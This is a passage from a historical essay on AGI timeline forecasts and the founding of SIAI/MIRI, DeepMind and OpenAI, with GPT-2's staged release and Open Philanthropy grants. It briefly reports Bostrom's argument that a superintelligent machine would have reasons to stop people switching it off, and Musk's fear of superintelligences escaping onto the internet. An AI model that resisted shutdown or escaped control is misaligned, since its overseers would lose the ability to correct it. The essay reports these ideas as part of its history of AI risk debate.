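Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, objected that most people as clever and well informed as Legg would not put nearly all their probability on the same eighteen years, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly with Legg. Legg answered "Let's hope that he's right", but dismissed Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, as shaky and close to philosophy. He said that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together had roughly similar estimates to his, but admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Shulman had the better argument. Legg's range could still turn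 out to contain the right answer, but that would not mean it was justified when he gave it. Legg seems to have widened the range later. In an interview from about 2011, he gave dates of 2018, 2028 and 2050 for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, which leaves far more room for a late arrival.

On the last day of 2011, Legg said his main forecast for AGI was unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards later dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Counting from the end of 2011, the peak is about 13 years away and the mean about 16. The median of such a curve is therefore the cube root of 13 × 16², or 14.9 years, which falls around the end of 2026. We are now at about the date by which Legg gave AGI even odds of arriving, so the forecast can hardly have failed yet, whatever one thinks of today's systems. It may also be hard to prove wrong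 later, because he predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did.

In the same 2011 post, he made a prediction that was easier to check. He expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned, that could solve simple problems it had not met before. By the end of 2019, researchers had built separate systems with rudimentary learned versions of these abilities, but nobody had seriously tried to combine them. In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Some readers thought it came close to his description, which would make his prediction about three years too early.

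Legg's date for AGI has hardly moved. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that he now gives even odds of an agent by 2028 that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which would include feats like new scientific theories, three to six years after that. But if he meant full AGI by "roughly human level" in 2009, his forecast has slipped by several years.

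### Goertzel's countdown and the AGI-09 survey

In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". A later talk was called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try" (*Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*). At SIAI's 2009 Singularity Summit, a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) heard him say that he had seven years left. Goertzel deserves some credit for keeping his target at about 2016 instead of promising another ten years each time.

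Goertzel had a particular design in mind and didn't get this date from a graph of computer speeds. He planned to combine many approaches to AI in one system, with different kinds of memory sharing a single knowledge base. He expected abilities to emerge from their interaction, which he called "cognitive synergy". In 2009 he illustrated the problem of ambiguous language with two characters and a dog in the virtual world Second Life. The blogger was unimpressed, since AI researchers had been struggling with that problem from the beginning. Goertzel ended by asking for money and programmers.

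The singularity had not happened by the end of 2016. A survey that Goertzel helped to run casts doubt on the defense that the forecast was never tested because people never really tried.

In March 2009, Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for AGI specialists. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median estimates gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. A typical specialist therefore gave even this milestone, well short of a singularity, at most a one-in-ten chance of arriving by Goertzel's date. When asked to assume $100 billion in funding for AGI (mistyped as $1 billion on some forms), participants moved their dates by only a few years.

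*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes why participants doubted that more funding would help. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several feared that a large increase in funding would slow research by turning scholars into fundraisers and administrators, and several mentioned well-funded failures such as Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. The researchers thought these doubts were probably sincere, because the participants themselves would have received the money. The doubts look mistaken in hindsight, given how much computing power and data recent progress has needed. But if money does help that much, Goertzel's design, which had little funding, was a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

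The survey showed disagreement more clearly than it pointed to a date. Participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about whether machines would first pass a Turing test, match a third-grader (aged eight or nine) or do science worthy of a Nobel Prize. One argued that Nobel-level work might be easier than the Turing test because a machine would not have to fake human quirks. Another foresaw that advances in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child. Four participants put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60 per cent, whoever built the first such AI.

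AI Impacts warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. A 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom didn't work on AGI, is consistent with this. In that poll, 41 per cent said computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. Goertzel and colleagues cite this poll and claim that it broadly agrees with their own results, which is hard to accept. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) are more careful in their academic paper, *How long until human-level AI?*, where they conclude only that human-level AI in the near term deserves serious consideration.

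| Forecast | Main basis | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: Turing test by 2029, singularity about 2045 | Price of computing power | Open |
| Legg: AGI most likely in 2025, 90% range 2018–2036 | Supercomputer speeds, neuroscience, machine learning | Open |
| Goertzel: singularity by 2016, given enough effort | His own approach to AI design | Date passed |
| AGI-09 attendees: Turing test, median 2040 | Individual judgement | Open |

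The forecasts tied to a measured trend have aged better than Goertzel's forecast and SIAI's original target of 2010, each of which depended on a single team's design. A whole industry drives the trend in computer speed, so it continues when any one project fails. But these are only a few cases, and the trend forecasts have survived partly because their dates were later. The 1996 mailing-list forecast of a singularity in about 2025 also extrapolated hardware, and it has already failed because it left no time for finding the algorithms. Legg expected better hardware to make the algorithms easier to find, and he allowed a wide range of dates for finding them.

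### SIAI plans to build the first safe AI

SIAI's plans depended less on dates. After 2003 Yudkowsky no longer believed that a superhuman AI would be good by default, but he still wanted to build one. If the first such machine would shape everything that followed, and most designs would be deadly, then someone who understood the danger had to build a safe one first. From 2007, SIAI's official mission was to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI. In a video from 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky said of building a Friendly AI, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." He described his job as working out how to build one and then building it.

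He had in mind an extremely ambitious machine that would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had reconciled their wishes. People in the field later called this kind of AI a *sovereign*, because it would run the long-term future itself. They contrasted it with a *task AI*, which would do one large but limited job and leave the rest to people.

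SIAI still had no team of programmers, so it set about building a community that might produce one. Yudkowsky's writing on rationality drew readers to LessWrong, and the Singularity Summits attracted donors and speakers. SIAI's 2011 strategic plan listed recruiting people and raising money as one of three core strategies, alongside solving problems in Friendly AI theory and running the institute better. This was patient work for an organisation in a race, and it makes the decade hard to classify as a full wave of urgency. In a 2013 discussion with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky doubted that handing research results to some random AGI project "30 years from now" would do much good. His limited urgency came from distrust of whoever else might build AI, and would have made sense even on a long timeline.

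The institute had much more success recruiting people than building AI. By early 2013 it could hand rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and the Summit to Singularity University. Under its new name, MIRI, it concentrated on mathematical research. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who was then running it, compromised on a new mission statement. MIRI would try to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a good effect on the world, and would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped this wouldn't be necessary, but he wrote that Yudkowsky still usually spoke of MIRI, or something equivalent to it, creating Friendly AI.

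### Wei Dai's criticism

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, had argued against this plan since 2004. In 2025 he claimed on LessWrong that it had been a bad plan even given what people could have known at the time. His main reason was what he calls *illegible* safety problems, which are dangers that the people building an AI don't recognise. A small team that means to settle humanity's future with one machine has to deal with every danger, including those it doesn't recognise. If the team believes it is in a race, it is likely to go ahead once it has dealt with the dangers it knows about.

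He had favoured slower measures, such as delaying AI and using embryo selection or cloning to raise more people of exceptional ability, who might then make better decisions about AI. These proposals depend heavily on timelines. Even if the techniques had been ready in 2004, a child born the following year would now be 21 and barely starting a research career. AI would have had to be delayed first, and SIAI was then too small to delay anyone else.

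By 2025 the plan was so old that Dai had to show it had existed. Yudkowsky's statement in the video and Muehlhauser's account from 2013 seem to confirm that it had. One researcher in the discussion accepted that there had been a real plan to build a sovereign in about 2004, give or take three years. But he said that when he entered the field, he had thought of the sovereign mainly as a test case for thought experiments and expected any practical attempt to involve something more like a task AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to calling the plan a "takeover". The disagreement was partly over whether MIRI meant to take charge of the world itself, or thought that someone legitimate should act and that MIRI might be the one to do it.

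The same researcher also thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided one really had a way to make it safe. Dai found this surprising from someone who had signed a public statement against building superintelligence. The two positions are consistent, but the case for building AGI first depends on having a way to make it safe, and Dai argues that a small team can't tell whether it has one.

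Dai considers Yudkowsky often seriously wrong or overconfident. Yudkowsky had given up first the rush to build any superhuman AI and then the sovereign, so Dai thought people should also be more suspicious of his third idea, the task AI. The researcher replied that this argument would prove too much, since plenty of people wrongly trust ciphers they have invented, yet experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure, at least against some kinds of attack and if certain mathematical conjectures hold. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can ever justify confidence in a design, but a weaker defense of the 2013 plan. Cryptographers learn which ciphers are safe by watching other people break them, and the builders of a first superhuman AI might not get to learn from a failure.

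Another participant defended racing in a different sense, as working as fast as possible without trying to beat anyone. On this view, governance can only buy time, and the lasting solution has to come from technical research. A critic answered that MIRI had not been cooperative in this way, because its research was closed, it trusted nobody else to build superintelligence, and its plan would probably have ended with some governments losing their power. The charge of closed research doesn't fit the period well, since MIRI made secrecy its default only in 2018. Judging by what Yudkowsky said in 2013, it is fair to say that MIRI trusted nobody else to build superintelligence.

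SIAI never came close to building the AI, so nobody can check whether hidden problems would have defeated the plan. I still think Dai has the stronger case about the plan. Its defenders mostly argue that it was less grand than he says or that rivals left SIAI no choice, but neither is a reason to think a small team would be better at noticing its own mistakes.

### Legg co-founds DeepMind

Legg also joined the builders, with more success. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to create AGI. He knew the danger. In his interview of about 2011, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

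Legg also explained that he wouldn't wait for a theory of safe AI because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. He thought abstract analysis of such a machine's dangers would be very shaky until researchers had something concrete to study. This was close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's approach. One reader objected that understanding AGI is different from building it, and that researchers could study a range of designs and verify that they were safe before trying any of them. Legg's view has held up better as a description of how people learn about AI, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on working systems. But it also gives a reason to build systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

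The founding of DeepMind shows that a forecast can age well and still lead to an action whose value people dispute. Because Legg took AGI in the 2020s seriously, he was among the first to organise a company around it, and his timing was good. It is much less clear whether he made the world safer. He put people who worried about AI in charge of a leading laboratory, but he also created a competitor that other developers feared. In the interview, he had worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, large companies or governments might be starting to "secretly panic" and an arms race might follow. Within five years, fear of DeepMind was one of the motives for founding OpenAI.

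## The public alarm of 2014–2015 and the founding of OpenAI

In the summer of 2014, Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book expanded on a point Bostrom had made to Yudkowsky in 1998, that an intelligent machine need not be a moral one. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any goal, and that nearly any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. He also argued that if it became powerful quickly, its makers might not get a second attempt. LessWrong readers already knew most of these arguments, but the book was by an Oxford professor and reached people who had never heard of LessWrong.

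Bostrom cited surveys in which the typical researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040, but he thought those researchers gave too little weight to much later dates. He didn't claim that superintelligence was close. He wanted work on controlling it to start early because controlling it might turn out to be harder than building it.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. By October he was comparing work on AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase Fortune used in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

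### Five years, ten at most

In November 2014, Musk wrote in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". He said that AI progress was close to exponential, that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was, and that he wasn't crying wolf about something he didn't understand. The comment soon disappeared from the site. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes the text and cites a response from his spokespeople.

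Musk had unusual access, since he had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, another company trying to build a humanlike AI. But readers had no way to check what he had seen. The person who posted Musk's comment in the LessWrong discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes* thought Musk's dates were very early compared with most people's. One reader with a technical background in AI saw "massive hurdles" that would take longer than five or ten years to overcome. Another remembered SIAI documents from about 2000 that had given the world until 2005 or 2010.

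Musk's five years ended in November 2019 and his ten in November 2024. He had said he wasn't talking about narrow AI, meaning programs built for one kind of task, and he wrote of "digital superintelligences" that might escape onto the internet. Nobody had built one by either date, so the forecast was wrong. One reader in 2014 proposed a looser test, under which bots that destroyed a tenth of all jobs or made anonymous communication unusable would also count. Neither had happened by November 2024.

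Musk repeated the mistake more cautiously in a private email of February 2016, writing that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50 per cent in two to three years but would likely pass 10 per cent. DeepMind had not done it by early 2019. That barely counts against Musk if he meant 10 per cent, but if he meant 50, it should roughly double the odds favouring a confident sceptic over him. According to a later comment in the LessWrong discussion, Musk now says he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, a prediction that is not yet resolved.

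### Preparing early, whatever the date

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation less than a year old, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. One session covered how and when people would create human-level AI. Another, on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, had Bostrom and Musk as speakers and Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky on the panel. The organisers excluded journalists and let nobody share a talk without the speaker's permission, so there is no full public record of the dates participants gave for human-level AI.

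The open letter that came out of the conference gave no date for human-level AI. It called research on making AI robust and beneficial "important and timely", and eventually had more than 8,000 signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI open letter*. The attached list of research priorities began with short-term matters such as AI's effect on the economy. Researchers could therefore sign the letter even if they thought human-level AI was many decades away.

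On 15 January, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he explained that "all these leading AI researchers" were saying that AI safety was important and he agreed with them, but he didn't mention his five-year timeframe.

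Open Philanthropy also contributed money, but for much less urgent reasons. It explained in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* that machines might plausibly match people at a wide range of mental tasks "sometime this century". It had paused its own inquiry into AI risk to wait for the Puerto Rico conference, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute used the money for 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of keeping AI weapons under human control, and set aside another $1.5 million for a research centre, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Oxford and Cambridge were to run the centre jointly, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes its subject as a "long-term prospect".

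Musk feared disaster by 2024, but the grant programme he paid for also made sense to people thinking about 2080, which is why the grants have aged better than his forecast. If he was wrong about the date, ten million dollars was a small loss for him, and the researchers could still use what they learned. The grants would have been a poor response to a real five-year deadline, though, since many academic projects take most of that time to produce anything.

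Not everyone who expected AI soon thought it was dangerous. One person arguing on LessWrong in 2014 worked at an AI start-up and hoped to surpass human performance on a wide range of tasks by 2018. He thought Musk's date was not far off and ridiculed the fear of what would follow.

### Someone other than Google

OpenAI, the more expensive response to the alarm, began with an email that Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, with start-up-style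 pay for the researchers. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this email and presents OpenAI's founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development.

By June, Altman's stated mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" and was drafting a letter in favour of regulation. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In October, Altman suggested that he and Musk start a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releases, according to 2026 trial exhibits described in TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*. A November email that OpenAI later published contains a plan for bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity.

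The urgency came from DeepMind's lead, much as SIAI's had come from distrust of its rivals. It did not depend on AGI being close. Musk, who did think AGI might be close, wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was also sure that overestimating a competitor was far better than underestimating one.

Altman moves too quickly from saying that nobody can stop AI to saying that a new competitor will help. Even if AI is inevitable, people can still affect how soon it comes and how many companies are rushing to build it. The founders also confused two dangers. They feared that one company or one man would control AGI, while Bostrom's book was mainly about a machine that nobody controls. Giving everyone such a machine would not protect them from it.

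In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted raised a similar objection with Musk. They had seen him praise open-source AI in interviews and warned that sharing the technology might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

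### The price of keeping up

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to provide whatever others did not. By OpenAI's account in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

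At first Sutskever did not think money was the main obstacle. When Musk complained in February 2016 that AI didn't "sound super hard", Sutskever replied that researchers lacked key ideas and that huge computers mattered less than the people with such ideas. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. Engineers had learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of graphics chips, so a laboratory with a big cluster could run experiments that were impossible on a small one. He noticed that breakthroughs tended to come from programs that took seven to ten days to train, since people lose track of slower experiments. Faster hardware would therefore make more ideas practical to test, and he expected it to improve tenfold each year for four or five years.

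From this he derived a date. In as little as four years, he wrote in July 2017, a single night's experiment would use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which puts the earliest arrival between 2023 and 2025. He and Greg Brockman, another founder, made a number of shorter forecasts in their emails to Musk, and these are easier to score:

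| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Master the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | July 2017 | Beat leading professionals in August 2017 |
| "Completely solve" adversarial examples (images altered to fool AI) | August 2017 | Missed |
| A real robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | October 2019 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed |
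| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Missed |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Arguable |
| OpenAI solves safety "at least in broad strokes" | January 2021 | Missed |

OpenAI's leaders made reliable predictions about a game they were already close to winning, but they were far too optimistic about nearly everything else, including safety. Sutskever was right that computing power would decide who could compete, but like Kurzweil, he was wrong about the route to AGI. He thought it would come from programs competing against each other in simulated worlds, whereas the most general systems since then grew out of language models, which the 2017 emails barely mention.

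OpenAI's founders came to believe that it needed far more hardware and that a nonprofit probably couldn't raise enough money to pay for it. They then fell out over who would control a for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk in September 2017 that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would let him become the dictator. Musk withdrew his funding and left the board in February 2018. He thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" unless it attached itself to Tesla, and that even this plan had only a small chance of working.

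### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter two months later. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and called the timeline uncertain. OpenAI worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race" with no time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

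Brockman had already argued for something like this in January 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", because it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The promise was unusual for an ambitious laboratory, and it depended on a timeline, because OpenAI would stand aside once it thought a rival was more likely than not to build AGI within two years.

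The promise was also easy to avoid keeping, because OpenAI would judge both how close a rival was and whether the rival's values were good enough. It would not apply to a rival that OpenAI thought reckless, though racing such a rival would be especially dangerous. In the same Charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI was therefore committed to competing until a rival met the promise's conditions, even though it hoped to avoid such competition at the end.

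OpenAI still cited the promise in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but it is missing from *Our principles*, the new statement that Altman published in April 2026. OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June, so Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, goes further than the evidence in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman (2026) does describe a different way of slowing down. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Unlike the 2018 promise, this could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. But Altman doesn't say what would trigger such a period, so outsiders have even less to hold him to.

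### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

The first test of OpenAI's caution came on 14 February 2019 and had little to do with AGI. OpenAI had trained a language model, GPT-2, on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, it could write a coherent page. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it took a few tries to get a good sample, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable.

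OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others online. It released a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and wasn't sure it was the right decision. It knew that other laboratories could reproduce the work, but hoped to give researchers time to discuss what to publish. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who built AGI would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, "you have to generate" the evidence.

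*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes the academic response as largely negative, with people calling the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for publicity. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* describes "massive blowback" and accusations of a media stunt. Newspapers made things worse by misrepresenting OpenAI's warning. A critical post carried by Zeus News cites a Guardian headline telling readers to "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

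The digital rights group EFF was more careful in its criticism. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to how it had done so, because hinting at a danger without backing it up carries its own risks. The magazine The Gradient published both an appeal to release the model and a defence of withholding it. The defence, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that those who drew comparisons with Photoshop overlooked how cheap fake text had become and how heavily people now relied on social media for the truth.

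OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time. Its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of them, on a scale of ten. Size here means the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns:

| Release in 2019 | Size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
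| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI was more willing to release the full model because it improved only slightly on the previous version. It did so on 5 November (Synced, 2019), reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *GPT-2 1.5B release* also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By then, other groups had already released larger models.

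Critics could fairly claim that the danger had not appeared, and GPT-2 became a standard example of crying wolf. But nine months without much misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the full model was not public during that time and the second-largest had been out for less than three months. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gives further reasons for releasing the larger versions, including what the company had learned about beneficial uses. Altman now calls the original fear "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing each level of AI so that society can adjust before the next.

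OpenAI's decision to withhold the model at first looks more reasonable than the fear behind it. OpenAI could publish the model later but could not take it back, so waiting was safer if it was unsure. The delay kept one model from other researchers for some months. But OpenAI handled the publicity badly, because it asked people to trust a warning while withholding much of what they needed to check it.

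### Did OpenAI speed up the race?

People who think OpenAI's founding was a mistake can make much of their case from the founders' emails. Before the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his new staff, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me," Musk wrote two months later. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that a lab that published its research but couldn't keep up "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and run it at a larger scale. OpenAI caught up with money from Microsoft, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed Google to rush out a rival.

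OpenAI was not solely responsible for the race. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily, and one of OpenAI's founding researchers had turned down a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. With that much money in the field, somebody would probably have built large language models before long. It is less likely that the same products would have appeared as early without OpenAI, which had organised itself around reaching AGI first.

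The defence of OpenAI's founding is that it put people who worried about AI in a position to influence how companies built it. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who signed the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, worked at OpenAI on training AI from human judgements of its behaviour, in a 2017 collaboration with Legg and others at DeepMind. Open Philanthropy found the argument for influence persuasive enough to give OpenAI $30 million. Safety researchers also now had advanced systems to study, as Legg had thought they should.

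Much of this evidence supports both sides. Training from human judgements made language models safer but also useful enough to sell. Anthropic's founders cared about safety, but their company became another strong competitor. The defence also holds only if the safety-minded people would have had less influence without OpenAI. That is doubtful for some of them, because DeepMind's founders had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and DeepMind's staff were already working on safety. In his email, Altman gave no reason to think Google would be more careless than a new laboratory under pressure to overtake it.

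Musk sued OpenAI. He had given it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business behind his back. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and to send $150 billion to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the case.

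The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. The emails are more useful, and they support the critics' narrower claim that OpenAI's founders knowingly entered a race and made competing in it more expensive. Whether the safety work was worth that depends on how much time was lost to the race and how much the researchers did with the time that remained, and nobody has a good measure of either.

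## Open Philanthropy acts on a one-in-ten chance, 2016–2022

Unlike Musk, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, came to treat the problem as urgent without confidently predicting an early date for dangerous AI. In May 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that transformative AI had at least a one-in-ten chance of arriving within twenty years, and that Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks from it a major priority. From then until 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded nearly $45 million to just two organisations, OpenAI and MIRI.

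### Where the 10 per cent came from

Karnofsky called this estimate moderately robust, and he was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would leave the chance at 1 per cent or more. One of his tests for what would count was AI that could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, unaided and at about the same cost. Another was AI that could entirely replace human scientists in developing a technology as important as those behind the industrial revolution. As of late 2026, about halfway through the twenty years, no system meets either test.

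Karnofsky relied only a little on surveys of experts. In the one he found most useful, leading researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 per cent chance that machines could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought and without breaking the problem into parts.

He relied more on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers he knew through effective altruism. They and a few others spent months listing the "core open problems" of AI, the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list didn't look especially long, several problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning (the training of many-layered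 neural networks) might be enough. Taken together, the group's estimates pointed to 10 per cent or more.

Karnofsky admitted that his friends were not a representative sample, but their picture of the field has held up well. He named learning without labelled examples as a problem that might be very hard and delay progress. Language models have since avoided much of this problem by learning from ordinary text.

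He had previously argued against spending money on a danger merely because nobody could prove its probability was tiny. He thought this case was different because his investigation could have come out the other way. He would have lowered his estimate if the list of problems had been longer or his advisers had given lower odds. He also didn't give 10 per cent to every exciting technology. He gave 5 per cent or less to other developments over the same twenty years, including lab-grown meat that could compete with ordinary meat.

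Karnofsky wrote that without the estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority. A year later Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, told an effective altruism audience that "a major criterion" for the work was whether it would be useful if AGI came within about twenty years (Dewey 2017). He named a fixed year, 2036, so that Open Philanthropy would not "always be saying 20 years later".

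### What the money bought

Dewey wanted to build a field of researchers so that transformative AI would not take the world by surprise. He thought this made sense even if time was short, because PhD students in machine learning already had most of the skills and could start immediately. Open Philanthropy made large grants to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, and planned a fellowship for students. Dewey was much less sure how to find people to study how governments and companies should behave. For that work he was funding Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which received just under $2 million in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) describes a smaller grant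 in July to a charity that worked with CHAI.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Past contributions, and doubt about its own critical review |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Partnership and a board seat |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | General support |
| July 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $403,890 | Work with CHAI |
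| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | A strong review of one result |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years | Committee's judgement |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 over two years | Committee's judgement |

The OpenAI grant was far larger than the others. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) bases much of its case on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive early. If it came within twenty years, the funder thought, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than any group that only worked on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so being close to a leading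 laboratory seemed better than betting on one line of research.

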